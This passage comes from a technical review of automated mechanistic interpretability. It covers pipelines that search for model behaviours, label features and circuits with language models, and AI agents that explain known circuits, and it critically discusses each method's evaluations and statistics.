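5. Find a circuit for each cluster, using zeros for the removed activations and the negative log probability of the real next token as the measure.

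In step 5, the text itself supplies the right answer, and replacing activations with zeros removes the need for counterfactual prompts. However, as with IOI, using zeros makes the circuit less specific. For subject–verb agreement, the circuit would also include whatever makes the model expect a verb at all.

The pipeline produced circuits for thousands of clusters. Marks and colleagues call it "fully-unsupervised" in their list of contributions but "near fully-automated" in their detailed description. People still designed the filters, chose the descriptions and clustering methods, selected clusters to examine, and interpreted the features. The team annotated two circuits in full, keeping nodes with an estimated effect above 0.4 in one and above 0.25 in the other, and put the remaining circuits online without labels.

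The evaluation was mostly qualitative. Marks and colleagues report that the clusters generally reveal interesting behaviours, but they do not report how many of the thousands of clusters do so. They call evaluating clusters and circuits an important open problem.

One of the annotated circuits continues numbered sequences, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". Some of its features advance many different numbers and letters by one. Others respond only to a particular number in a repeated pattern, and help the model predict "4" after "3" in the same position. The other circuit predicts "to" before a verb. It has one route for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that come before "to", as in "They asked us to".

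Each of these clusters looked like a single mechanism until the team read its circuit, so grouping predictions by internal similarity doesn't guarantee one mechanism per group. Rai and colleagues had the same difficulty when they clustered prompts within a task. In the team's circuits, a person could at least see the mixture of mechanisms, because the features were specific enough to interpret.

Earlier studies had used hand-designed prompts to examine how models continue sequences and copy patterns. Rediscovering these behaviours suggests that the pipeline finds something real, but it is weaker evidence that the pipeline can find behaviours researchers would have missed. The filter also excludes all mistakes and low-confidence predictions, which are among the behaviours people may most want explained.

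### A search through 1,000 Wikipedia prompts

Attribution graphs also need no counterfactual prompt, since they trace the model's prediction on a single text. The obstacle to a large search is the time it takes to read the graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that a full graph takes one to two hours of manual work. They had GPT-5 mini describe the features and group them into supernodes, which cost about five cents for a heavily pruned graph.

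They used this procedure to study Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Half of the prompts also included the preceding sentence. Like Marks and colleagues, they filtered the text first, but they used a different rule about confidence.

| | Marks and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of text | The Pile | Wikipedia articles found through a list of topics, plus random pages |
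| Model's prediction | Must be correct | Must be correct |
| Probability of the prediction | Above about 74% or 90% | At most 80% |
| Excluded predictions | Repetitions of an earlier pair of tokens | Common function words, punctuation and word fragments |

Only a few percent of the candidates passed the filter. A second language model, GPT-5.4, then rated every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria that Patel and colleagues had written:

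- a hidden intermediate concept or a chain of reasoning steps
- several candidate answers or separate pathways at once
- abstract concepts instead of words from the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other interesting structure

The instructions illustrate the first four criteria with findings from earlier research, such as the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin. The last two criteria allow for unexpected findings, but the examples probably steer the ratings towards kinds of mechanism researchers already know.

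The rating model also depended on GPT-5 mini's labels. It received the prompt, the prediction, the supernodes and a sample of feature descriptions, but not the edges of the graph. If the labels missed a mechanism, the rating model was unlikely to detect it. This could realistically happen, because when Patel and colleagues used the same labelling procedure on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described an arithmetic mechanism.

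The ratings reduced the 1,000 graphs to 10 for human review, and Patel and colleagues judged two of these interesting.

In one case, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the team let the model continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features may just make "Fork" a more likely next word. An experiment could separate these explanations by suppressing the river features after the model has produced "Fork" and checking whether it still names a river. The team reports interventions on its prompts about capital cities, but not on this one.

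The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continued with "Animated". The most likely continuations were all award categories, and the graph contained a supernode for each. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model promotes several answers in parallel. This is less surprising than the river example, because the output probabilities are already spread across several plausible categories. The filter also favoured such prompts by excluding any on which the model was more than 80% confident.

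### What two graphs out of ten can show

The search shows that a program can narrow 1,000 graphs down to few enough for people to read, and that some of the selected graphs are worth reading. It doesn't show that the ratings helped, because Patel and colleagues did not report reviewing randomly chosen graphs for comparison. If two out of ten random graphs had been equally interesting, the ratings would not have improved the selection.

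Two interesting graphs are also too few to estimate a rate. If the ten graphs are treated as a random sample of highly rated ones, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are interesting runs from about 3% to 56%. No person reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the number of interesting ones the ratings missed is unknown, and two in 1,000 is a minimum for the whole collection.

A fairer test would mix highly rated graphs with random ones and ask reviewers to judge them without knowing which were which. If 20% of the highly rated graphs and 5% of the random ones were interesting, the test would need about 75 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading those 150 graphs would be a lot of work, but much less than reading all 1,000. Reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as interesting, and then confirm the proposed mechanisms with interventions.

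### Leaving the answer open

Other recent work automates a smaller part of the choice. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, have a person supply the prompt but not the answer to explain. They used 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 different responses to each from Qwen3-8B. For every response, they recorded its meaning as a list of numbers and estimated how much each transcoder feature in the prompt contributed to the response's tokens. They then grouped the responses by minimising

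loss = H + β × [γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_mechanism]

Each D measures how much the responses within a group differ, in meaning or in the features behind them. The penalty H grows as the responses spread over more groups. A larger β gives more groups, and γ sets the relative importance of meaning and features. The program finds the number of groups, but a person still chooses β and γ.

The two kinds of similarity often don't match, since responses with nearly the same meaning can depend on different features, and responses with different meanings can depend on similar ones. In 94% of the settings tested, the combined method had a lower weighted sum of the two differences than grouping by meaning or mechanism alone. This is a weak test, because the method directly minimises that sum. Cho and colleagues also report that changing the features associated with a group gives causal evidence for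 those features' role. Their method outputs groups with associated features, and they leave tracing a circuit for each group as a follow-up.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, also look for behaviours that nobody has specified. They train sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that correspond to ways of reasoning, including some that nobody had defined beforehand. These directions can help researchers decide what to study, but they don't show how the model's parts produce the behaviour.

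### Dividing the whole model first

A more ambitious approach is to split the entire model into parts before anyone chooses a behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They approximate each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes to one direction in its output, u. An extra term covers any difference from the original weights. Training favours a set of pieces in which only a few matter for any given text. It also requires the model's output to stay about the same when the unimportant pieces are removed in any combination, including those an opposing program selects to do the most damage.

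Nobody has to supply a task or a counterfactual prompt for this step. Some of the resulting pieces have roles that a researcher would be unlikely to choose as a task. For example, two pieces in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". But to trace full circuits, Bushnaq and colleagues still chose specific behaviours as case studies, namely gendered possessive pronouns and closing brackets.

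Saving computation is another reason to return to chosen behaviours. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) say that scaling this kind of decomposition to large models takes vast amounts of computing. Their version finds only the pieces that process selected inputs and groups everything else into one large piece. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with about 7% of the computing needed for the model's full decomposition. This saving depends on someone first choosing to study CSS.

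## Can a program group and label the parts?

After a search has narrowed a model down to a circuit, someone still has to work out what the parts do. For an attribution graph, which traces the features behind one prediction, a researcher usually interprets the features one by one, looking at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the tokens it promotes, and deciding what they have in common. The researcher then groups features that seem to play the same role into a supernode.

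Grouping and labelling features takes judgement. When Gemma-2-2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one active feature responds to "capital" in texts about finance, and another responds to big cities such as New York and Mumbai. The researcher has to decide whether to group the finance feature with the features for capital cities, give it its own group, or leave it out.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) estimate that the work takes an experienced reader about two hours per graph. Patel and colleagues give a similar estimate of one to two hours. Both figures are rough because they come from earlier reports by people who know the method well. At one to two hours per graph, 1,000 graphs would take one person between six months and a year of full-time work.

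### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the whole step for circuits made of MLP neurons. They argue that strongly activating passages can mislead, because readers tend to describe the words right next to the activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore groups neurons by what drives them and what they affect:

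1. Take a set of related prompts and find the neurons that matter on each one, using relevance patching. Keep a neuron if it contributes more than 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens.
2. Make two lists for each neuron on each prompt. One records how much each input token contributed to its activation, and the other how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the five logits.
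3. Score how similar every pair of neurons is, and average the score over the prompts where both appear.
4. Divide the neurons into a chosen number of clusters, which serve as supernodes.
5. Have a language model, the explainer, write several descriptions of each cluster's inputs and outputs. A second model call, the simulator, receives only a description and the prompts, and predicts the numbers in the lists. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real numbers.
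6. Have another model condense the two descriptions into a short label.

The score in step 3 is

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the similarity of the two input lists and b that of the two output lists, with negative values set to 0. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a is 0.9, but one promotes "Texas" and the other suppresses it, so b is 0. A plain average would be 0.45, while this formula gives 0 and keeps them apart. On questions about state capitals, with 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output. Three standard clustering methods applied to the joined lists produced between 10% and 23% such pairs.

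### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel and colleagues use a much simpler pipeline, which they also used for their search through Wikipedia prompts. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
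2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing group, leaves it out, or occasionally starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging groups that mean the same thing, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

This costs around 60 cents for a graph with about 585 features. The model receives no information about each feature's layer or token position, or about which features influence which others.

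Much of the human judgement is now in the instructions, which tell the model to separate features that represent a concept from those that promote it as the next word, to leave out most grammatical patterns, and to use names of at most five words. They also solve the problem of the finance feature by having the model put features for a different sense of a word into one group, such as "capital (general)".

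### Testing features on new prompts

Birardi and Paulo use a language model only to write test prompts, called probes, and leave the sorting to fixed rules. For the Dallas question, the probes include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records where each feature is most active in each probe and assigns one of four roles:

| Role | Pattern across the probes |
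|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same meaningful word in at least 80% of probes |
| Concept | Peaks on several related words |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the text, with no clear peak |
| Say X | Peaks on words such as "is" or "the", just before a particular word |

One feature, for example, peaks on "the" and "as" across the probes, in positions where "capital" comes next. The program names it "Say (capital)" and merges it with other features that have the same role and name. The Dallas question alone would leave the feature's role unclear, because it peaks there on "is" and could be detecting that word.

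Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why a feature ended up in a group. But Birardi and Paulo set parts of the rules by hand, adjusting the cut-offs on a few pilot graphs and writing a list of 87 English function words. On a French prompt, the grouping was incoherent until they added French function words. Changing any of the four main cut-offs by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features, so the roles are fairly stable. There may be more than four roles, though, since statistical tests on the same measurements favoured between 8 and 13 groups.

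### Descriptions that rely less on example text

The two methods in Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, describe single features of a transcoder. The first, WeightLens, needs neither a text collection nor a language model to write the description. As in an attribution graph, the effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a weight. WeightLens calculates that weight as d · e, where d is the direction that the earlier feature writes to and e is the direction that the later feature reads from. Both directions are fixed, so calculating the weight doesn't require running any text. WeightLens works through the layers in order:

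1. Compare the feature's reading direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens that match unusually well.
2. Find earlier features with an unusually strong connection to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each candidate token through the model and keep only those that really activate the feature.

This method produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The other features mostly respond to context, so no single token describes them. Descriptions based on example text were also worse for those features.

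The second method, CircuitLens, accounts for context. It samples 100 passages across a feature's full activation range and traces which earlier tokens reached the feature through attention. It then hides all other tokens, groups passages that activate the feature through similar routes, and has a language model describe each group before merging the descriptions.

CircuitLens can reveal patterns that are hard to see from a feature's activations alone. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was active on all sorts of nouns. Hiding the irrelevant tokens showed that the nouns referred to something specific or already mentioned, often marked by "the", "this" or "former". CircuitLens can also trace which later words a feature promotes. A feature in layer 21 was active on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to produce phrases such as "based on". CircuitLens still needs example text.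 A collection of 2.3 billion tokens gave better descriptions than one of 24 million, although the smaller one was competitive.

### Comparison with human annotators

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with human ones on eight supernodes that researchers had selected by hand for the Dallas question. An expert wrote a description of each supernode using the same information the explainer was given. The simulator then scored both sets of descriptions. A score of 1 means that its predictions correlated perfectly with the real numbers.

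| Described | Human, average score | ADAG, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that drive the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on the output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On inputs, ADAG and the expert each did better on four of the eight groups. On outputs, ADAG did better on seven and tied on one. However, ADAG's score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by this same measure, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both explainer and simulator, so it may just be good at predicting from descriptions in its own style. The scoring also used the same prompts the explainer had read. With only eight groups, it is safest to conclude only that the program matches an expert at writing descriptions that a language model can use to predict these numbers.

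A high score doesn't guarantee readable text either. When ADAG ran on all the capital questions, its description of the inputs to one cluster began with the meaningless word "mustacheardownloader", although the short label, "North Carolina", was sensible.

Patel and colleagues instead compared the program's groupings with those people had made, using 15 graphs that people had annotated. They had a language model write new descriptions for both kinds of group, then gave a model two tests. In feature detection, it had to find the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

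| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Program, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Program, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The program's lead on feature detection probably comes from how the test works rather than from better judgement. The model in that test is given only written descriptions of features, the same descriptions the program used to sort them. People could also consider a feature's position in the graph, but the test gives no credit for that. In text detection, where the model is given the original passages, people and the program do equally well.

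The 93.4% for all features may also be inflated. The wrong options come from features left out of every group, and if a program groups nearly all the relevant features, those left over are mostly irrelevant and so easier to rule out. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, the program was also well ahead on feature detection and about level on text detection.

These tests measure whether a label predicts when a group is active or which tokens it promotes, not whether the account of the computation is true. The label "Texas" could fit a group in every passage even if the model computed "Austin" another way. A set of groups can also score well and still omit a key step.

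Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions asking for the capital of the state or country containing a given place. The program found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the program had not grouped them. This is a good result, but the task favoured the program because its instructions include preserving intermediate steps and even mention neighbouring states.

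This pipeline's labels rarely described how the model adds. ADAG did better on addition, probably because it compared neurons across all 10,000 sums in the dataset instead of relying on passages of ordinary text. Its clusters for 18 + 24 included one for sums near 42 and another for even sums.

### What happens when researchers change the groups

Steering tests the labels more directly. Researchers switch a group off or strengthen it and check whether the output changes as the label implies. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off ADAG's "capital city first token" cluster made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, as if the model had identified the state but not its capital. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off any other cluster left "Austin" at 87.9% or higher.

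The labels were less accurate in Qwen3 32B. Switching off a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues interpret it as a general cluster for capitals, which fits the effect but not the label. For 18 + 24, switching off or doubling any single cluster did not change the top answer. Switching off the cluster for even sums slightly raised the probability of the odd answers 41 and 43, which is consistent with its label.

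ADAG was also applied to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, the user has five pills left, has forgotten which to take next and is in a hurry. ADAG sorted the relevant neurons into 20 clusters, using more than 150 variants of the prompt. The table gives the share of 50 responses that contained harmful advice, which was 28% without steering.

| Cluster label | Switched off | Doubled |
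|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first cluster behaves as its label suggests. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and it is also stronger in variants that produce more harmful advice. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, although removing a safety mechanism should have increased it. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful advice, also the opposite of what its label implies. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication reminders" cluster is actually involved in following instructions generally.

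One likely reason for these mismatches is that ADAG describes a cluster's effect on the first token of the response, while the harm depends on everything that follows. Steering can also damage the model's output. Switching off the first cluster raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

Patel and colleagues found that switching off the groups for the unstated state or country lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. The increase is more informative, because the decrease may reflect general disruption. Birardi and Paulo found that random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did in three of their four sets of questions.

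Their own test required the model to change to a specific new answer. To turn the Dallas question into one about California, for example, they suppressed the groups for Texas and its capital and strengthened the groups the program found for California. A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They compared the labelled groups with the same number of random features from the same layers, and with the most influential features regardless of label.

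| Question | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did far better than either control on the first two tasks. Their scores are generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. For capitals, the best combination at a fixed strength succeeded in 43.6% of swaps. That combination includes features for the answer itself, so a success does not prove that the model reached the answer through the state. Strengthening only the state features worked in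 24.1% of cases, which is better evidence for the two-step account.

The failures can expose wrong labels. In one swap from Windows to the virtual-reality company Oculus, strengthening the "company" features made the model name an Oculus product, the Rift, instead of the founder. The features apparently represented the product more than the company.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human ones only for Dallas, the one graph in their dataset that someone had annotated. They tried to change the answer to Austin for questions about the other 49 states. The program's groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, which is effectively a tie. When the team shuffled the names of the human groups, no swap worked. The human groups needed an average of 4 strengthened features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the program's, because the person had selected a few features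 that were enough to change the answer, while the program had collected nearly all the related ones. The comparison covers only the strengthening half of each swap, because the features to suppress always came from the program.

Steering, which means changing a feature and observing the output, is a weaker test for single features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues included a score for whether the output moves in the direction the feature's description implies. Scores were low for all methods, including those that base descriptions on example text. They attribute this partly to redundancy in the model and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead.

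### Choices left to people

None of these methods chooses the prompt or behaviour to explain, and each one needs further settings.

| Method | What people still set |
|---|---|
| ADAG | The related prompts, the cut-off for keeping a neuron, the number of clusters |
| Three passes with GPT-5 mini | The pruning threshold, the rules for what makes a useful group |
| Probe prompting | The cut-offs for each role, the list of function words |
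| WeightLens | How strong a connection must be to count, whether to include promoted tokens |
| CircuitLens | The text collection, how similar the routes must be to form a group |

Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand: 64 for the state-capital questions, 20 for the medical prompt and 256 for addition. Many of the 64 clusters concern a single state, such as Iowa, Hawaii or Nevada. With 16 clusters, some would have to cover several states, and a reader might no longer see a separate step for Texas.

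## Can AI agents replace the researcher who explains a circuit?

Labelling programs such as ADAG run the same steps on every circuit. An AI agent, which is a language model that can call tools or run code, can instead choose each experiment after reading the result of the last, as researchers do in manual analysis.

Two teams tested in 2026 whether agents can explain circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues used circuits that people had already explained (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*). Khan, Kohli and colleagues mainly used small models built to contain known circuits (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*). Both teams gave the agent a list of the circuit's components, so their results cover explaining a circuit but not locating it.

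### How the loop works

Both agents study one component at a time, in rounds:

1. Collect observations, such as where a head attends or how an MLP's output varies between tokens.
2. State one or more hypotheses about what the component does.
3. Design an intervention that could prove a hypothesis wrong, and run it.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the result fits. Otherwise revise it and test again.

Khan and colleagues call their agent HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). They traced its analysis of a two-layer model that gives the share of items so far that are "x" at each position in a list. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first MLP's output for "x" was very different from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical to one another. It hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and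 also did the reverse. Each replacement had almost the same effect on the answer as changing the letter itself, so HYVE kept the hypothesis.

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, convert a component's output into scores for possible next tokens, and write its own prompts. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

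One of those components was head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the first results, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything and promoted that person's name. The agent proposed five explanations, then tried sentences with other verbs, three people, and companies instead of people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action.

This description is close to the published role, but it attributes the choice of name to this head. Wang and colleagues traced that choice to the S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. The agent could hardly have discovered the S-inhibition heads' role, because it examined each head separately and had no tool for patching the path from one head to another.

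### Agreement with the experts

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with six published analyses.

| Model | Task | Groups in the published analysis | Heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Greater-Than | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-2 Small | Three-letter acronyms | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Colours of objects | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 | 0 |
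| LLaMA-7B | Objects in boxes | 4 | 64 | 0 |

Three measures scored the agent's agreement with the experts. For the first, GPT-5 read the agent's description of each component and chose the published explanation that fitted it best. The score is the share of components matched to the right group. The second measure does the same with the agent's descriptions of whole groups. The third compares only the groupings, pairing the agent's groups with the experts' so that as many components as possible match. If the experts group five heads as ABC and DE, and the agent groups them as AB and CDE, four of the five match, for a score of 80%.

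As a baseline, the team gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it explain each component in a single pass. The agent and the baseline both did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the experts. Although the agent could choose its own experiments, it was not consistently better than the baseline.

The scoring may be too coarse to show a difference. GPT-5 only had to pick the closest of two to seven published explanations, so a description could contain errors and still count as correct. In the Greater-Than circuit, one expert group contains all the heads and the other all the MLPs, so a program could reproduce the grouping without running any experiments. The agent often used its extra experiments to check whether an explanation held on new kinds of prompt. Haklay and colleagues see this as an important advantage over the baseline, but they did not score it.

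*Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports a similar result for single features from a sparse autoencoder. An agent that could test its hypotheses matched the scores of Delphi, a labelling library that does not use an agent. Human experts scored lower than both. The scores alone don't show whether the experts understood the features less well or wrote descriptions that the scoring method handled badly.

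### When the published answer is doubtful

When an agent disagrees with a published analysis, the agent isn't always wrong. Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head could still act as a previous token head on IOI prompts, but the label describes its general behaviour poorly.

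Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in the circuit for objects in boxes. Prakash and colleagues had labelled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", which attend to the right object and copy it to the output. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, only 12 attended most strongly to the right object on more than half of them, and one did so on just 2%. Another head's top output token was a wrong object from the prompt 66% of the time. A head can contribute to the right answer while spreading its attention over several tokens, so these figures don't prove the labels wrong. But an agent that described such a head accurately could lose points for it.

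### Remembering the answer

An agent may also agree with a published analysis because its model was trained on that analysis. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit, without giving it experimental results or web access, it listed the heads by number, including all 16 heads in five of the published classes, from the previous token heads to the name movers. Its only errors in those classes were two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

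Nothing in the ordinary runs made this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and it made mistakes on a circuit it could largely recite.

A model can make a good guess about a circuit even without recalling the paper. Claude reported no specific knowledge of the circuit for objects in boxes, but its general account of how a model might solve the task was close to the published one. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in detail, and many of the explanations involve similar steps, such as finding a repeated word or copying a name.

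To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, the team corrupted their results on IOI. They randomly rearranged the values in each result and mixed the rearranged version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × rearranged

When α is 0, the agent gets the true results, and when α is 1, it gets only the rearranged ones. Accuracy fell sharply for both the agent and the single-pass baseline once α went above 0.7. If Claude were reciting the circuit from memory, accuracy would have stayed high even at 1, so both methods depended on the experiments.

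Below that point, the noise had little effect, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern. If a head gives 90% of its attention to "Mary" and α is 0.6, "Mary" still gets at least 36%, and most of the rest goes to a random word that changes from prompt to prompt. Across ten prompts, the right name would still stand out. The test rules out pure recall, but memory may still have helped Claude interpret the clean results.

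### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also developed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately exchanged the weights that determine where the heads attend and the weights that determine what they copy. They measured how far each exchange moved the model's next-token probabilities and averaged the two distances.

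A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads in each circuit. "Best" is the highest-scoring grouping from repeated runs.

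| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best | Single pass, average | Single pass, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Three-letter acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
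| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both systems grouped the heads better than chance, but usually less well than the experts. On the objects-in-boxes task, which has the largest circuit, even their best groupings were much worse than the experts'. The agent again had no clear advantage over a single pass. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts'. Researchers could therefore run an agent several times on a new circuit and keep the grouping with the highest score.

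Even the experts' groups scored no higher than 0.21, so either the heads in each group share a function only loosely or the test is a rough measure of shared function. For example, two heads that barely affect the output will seem similar because swapping their weights changes little. The test also doesn't evaluate the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly but explain every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

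### Circuits whose roles are known

Khan and colleagues avoided memorised answers by using 84 models from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs. They excluded its two IOI models because an agent might recall that circuit. The remaining circuits have 163 components. The team worked out each component's role from the line of the program it carries out, described the role in a sentence and assigned one of five tags.

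| Tag | Type of component | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms each item separately |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more signals |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects whether an item has some property |
| Aggregator | Head | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example by counting |
| Router | Head | 11 | Moves information from one position to another |

HYVE received the tags only after finishing its experiments, so that they would not limit its hypotheses. It then chose a tag for each component, wrote a short description, and stated what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions, and the team used the lower score for each. These scores agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

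| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that calls every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen did only slightly better. The quality of the role descriptions is a more demanding measure, since a partly correct description gets 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0. The best model averaged only 0.59.

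The circuits are also much simpler than those in ordinary language models. They average fewer than two components and carry out small, well-defined procedures such as counting or sorting.

### Where the loop breaks down

Khan and colleagues read HYVE's work on 17 components to find where it went wrong. The errors rarely came from forming hypotheses. With GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, nearly every hypothesis followed from the observations. Qwen more often added details its observations did not support.

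Testing the hypothesis was harder. Human judges rated each planned test from 0 to 2 on whether it could support or refute the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The judges agreed with each other less on these ratings than on the final explanations, so small differences mean little. Although GPT-5.4 scored highest for its planned tests, nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude wrote the most reliable code. Common coding errors included mismatched array sizes and misuse of the software library.

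A weak test can miss an error in how a component is described, as in the model that computes the share of "x". The model's second component is a head that attends equally to all positions so far and averages the signal from the MLP. One of HYVE's descriptions was right that the head computes the running share, but wrong that it attends more to positions with an "x". A planned test for this head replaced its output with an average and measured the change in the answer. That test can show that the model needs the head, but not how the head attends. The attention pattern would have shown which description was right.

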